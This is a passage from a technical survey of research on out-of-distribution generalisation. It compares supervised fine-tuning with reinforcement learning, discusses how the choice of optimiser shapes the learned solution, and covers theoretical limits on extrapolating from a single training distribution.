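Developers can also train language models by imitation, as in supervised fine-tuning, or by reward, as in reinforcement learning (RL). In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on rules and images that differed from those in training. They first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised fine-tuning, then continued with one method or the other, using the same amount of computation for each.

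One task was a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other was finding a route through a city, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt included the new rule each time.

| Test | Before | After more supervised fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
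| Cards, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, new direction words (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Cards shown as images, red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL did better in every test, although 15.0% is a modest success. It failed without prior supervised fine-tuning, because the model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards. It also couldn't fix a model that had received too much supervised fine-tuning and kept applying the old rule.

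Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the comparison but tested the models throughout training. Accuracy with the new card values peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then fell, while accuracy with the old values kept rising. RL restored much of the lost accuracy but generally did not raise it above the earlier peak. On a wider set of unfamiliar benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 55.3 at its peak, 51.1 at the end of supervised fine-tuning and 54.6 after RL. Comparing against the peak favors supervised fine-tuning, because Jin and colleagues used OOD scores to find it, and a developer may not have those scores.

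Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the supervised models ignored a rule printed in the prompt because the rule never changed in training. They used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and asked a fine-tuned Qwen model to give its moves as numbers instead of "up", "down", "left" and "right". It never succeeded, but when they kept the new prompt and scored the answers by the old words, it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzle but had learned to disregard the instruction, much as Marcus's network had learned nothing from a digit that was always 0. Training with random words for the four moves raised success with numbers from 0% to 89%.

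After Huan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics damaged other skills, two more studies looked at training on mathematics. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that such experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long worked solutions. One pass through the data brought little gain outside mathematics and some losses. After eight passes, accuracy had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming. For the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave better science results than one pass through 20,000 (59.9% against 46.8%), so repetition did not just make the model memorise the solutions.

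The models that Jin and colleagues trained got worse as training continued, while those that Ren and colleagues trained got better. The data may explain the difference, since long, checked solutions to varied problems contain methods that are useful elsewhere, such as going back to correct a mistake. Ren and colleagues also found that poor solutions hurt performance, that weaker models gained little, and that the models became more willing to answer harmful requests.

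Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that a model trained with RL typically learns from eight attempts at each problem, while the supervised model sees one solution. When they gave the supervised model as many attempts as RL, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it did as well as RL on general reasoning. It did better than RL when 90% of the attempts came from an RL-trained copy of the model and 10% from a larger model. Getting most of that data required running RL first, so the experiment shows only that imitation can pass on what RL has found.

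*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still assumes this gap exists in models that handle both images and text, and proposes filtering the supervised data to narrow it. But the later comparisons suggest that unvarying prompts, short training and too few solutions explain much of what Chu and colleagues attributed to imitation itself.

### Does the optimiser choose the solution?

Researchers can also change the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, while keeping the loss and the data the same. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by their speed. In their view, different optimisers also lead to different kinds of solution, and designers could choose an optimiser to get the kind of solution they want.

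A variation on the two-feature example supports the principle. Let two general features each equal $y$ and the shortcut equal $1.5y$. Gradient descent from zero gives weights in the proportions $(1,1,1.5)$. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each weight's steps by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so here all three weights grow equally. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly. If the shortcut reverses, the score under gradient descent is proportional to $1+1-2.25=-0.25$ and every answer is wrong, while the score under Adam is proportional to $1+1-1.5=0.5$ and every answer is right.

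Adam isn't safer in general. For example, when one general feature equals $y$ and a shortcut is spread over two inputs of $0.6y$ each, reversing the shortcut leaves gradient descent with a positive margin, $1-0.72=0.28$, but Adam with a negative one, $1-1.2=-0.2$.

To study forgetting, Pascanu and colleagues' position paper trained small networks on three scrambled versions of MNIST, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights affect one another's gradients, retained more of their performance on earlier tasks than those trained with AdamW (a version of Adam) or plain stochastic gradient descent. Their features also varied in fewer directions. This is evidence that Shampoo finds a qualitatively different solution, but not that the solution works better on unfamiliar inputs. Chou and colleagues found that low-dimensional features often transferred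 worse to new classes, so the same property could be a disadvantage elsewhere.

### What one training distribution cannot settle

Most of the successful remedies add information that the original data lacked, such as group labels or edits that preserve the right answer. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, argue that some such addition is unavoidable. Suppose two functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average (as a root mean square) within the training range, and we have $n$ examples with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then no method can identify the function behind the data, whichever of the two it is, with a probability above

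$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\sigma=0.5$ and 100 examples, the limit is 54%, hardly better than guessing. With a million examples it is almost 100%, so the formula rules out almost nothing, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that several of their experiments fall in this region. Enough data can therefore separate two functions that differ slightly inside the range, but no amount of data from that range can separate functions that agree there exactly, like the copying rule and the write-0 rule on even numbers.

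The extra information can come from the way we present the input. In one experiment, two identical networks learned the sine curve between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, one from the number $x$ and the other from $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. Both had an average error of about 0.3% in that range. Between $\pi$ and $3\pi$, the first had an error of 155.9% and the second 0.3%. The second network had an easy task, since one of its inputs was already the answer. A slightly wrong assumption about the frequency can be hard to spot. In a related test with several periodic inputs, features with a frequency 10% too low gave a lower in-distribution error than the correct features, but about 30 times their OOD error.

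Aguilar and colleagues' test on Camelyon17, the tumour images from several hospitals, is closer to practical use. A ResNet-18 trained on three hospitals had an AUC of about 0.998 on new images from those hospitals and 0.754 on images from another. Hospitals stain their tissue differently, so they converted every image to one standard stain, taken from a single training image. The AUC at the new hospital rose to 0.984, and results varied much less between training runs. Applying a random colour change of the same mathematical form instead lowered the AUC to 0.631. The comparison is good evidence that stain colour caused most of the failure, and that the network could recognise tumours at the new hospital once that difference was removed.

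### A general solution or a larger extended training space?

A remedy can raise OOD accuracy without producing a general solution, just by enlarging the region where a narrow solution works. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes ReLU networks that learn $x^2$ from points between −3 and 3. More points in that range help the network place its bends, but outside the range it still continues in a straight line. If that line has the true curve's slope at $x=3$, the network returns 51 at $x=10$ instead of 100. Training on points out to 5 would make it accurate at 4 and raise its answer at 10 to 75, still short of 100.

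To tell the two outcomes apart, we have to test a change that the remedy did not cover. Alavi added four more shortcuts to the cat and dog images and removed only the original four. On images where only the new shortcuts were misleading, accuracy was on average 42.4 points lower than with ordinary training. The new shortcuts should have done little harm if training had produced a general way of recognising the animals. The network had instead learned to ignore the four shortcuts that the edits covered, and it relied on the others.

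Lin and colleagues' card game allows a similar check. Some of their training data varied the value of the face cards, but never above 10. Some also included worked reasoning, not just the answer. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 12 | Some numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, one rule | 23% | 7% | 2% | 0% |
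| Answers, varied rules | 71% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Reasoning, one rule | 90% | 85% | 80% | 26% |
| Reasoning, varied rules | 93% | 90% | 84% | 29% |
| RL | 80% | 82% | 69% | 22% |

Training on varied rules with answers alone enlarged the extended training space. The model learned to read the stated value of a face card, but only among numbers it had practised with. Training on worked reasoning produced a more general solution, which also worked for larger numbers that were in no training example. Hands of five cards remained difficult, perhaps because there are many more combinations to search. The reasoning came from another model that Lin and colleagues had trained on the game with RL, so this table is also weak evidence for preferring imitation to RL.

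By the same standard, the navigation result of Chu and colleagues is stronger evidence than success after training on varied prompts would be. Their RL training used only compass directions, and the model still improved on instructions that used "left" and "right". It already scored 80.8% before RL, though, so RL mostly had to preserve and improve an existing ability.

Developers can build such a check into training by holding back data from just outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues tried this with the sine curve, choosing among four ways of presenting the input. Using ordinary cross-validation, which tests on held-out points inside the range, they chose periodic features in 81.3% of trials and a polynomial in the rest. When they tested on a strip just beyond the range instead, they chose periodic features every time. This test helps only if the candidates already differ in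 that strip, and a network that passes may still fail further out.
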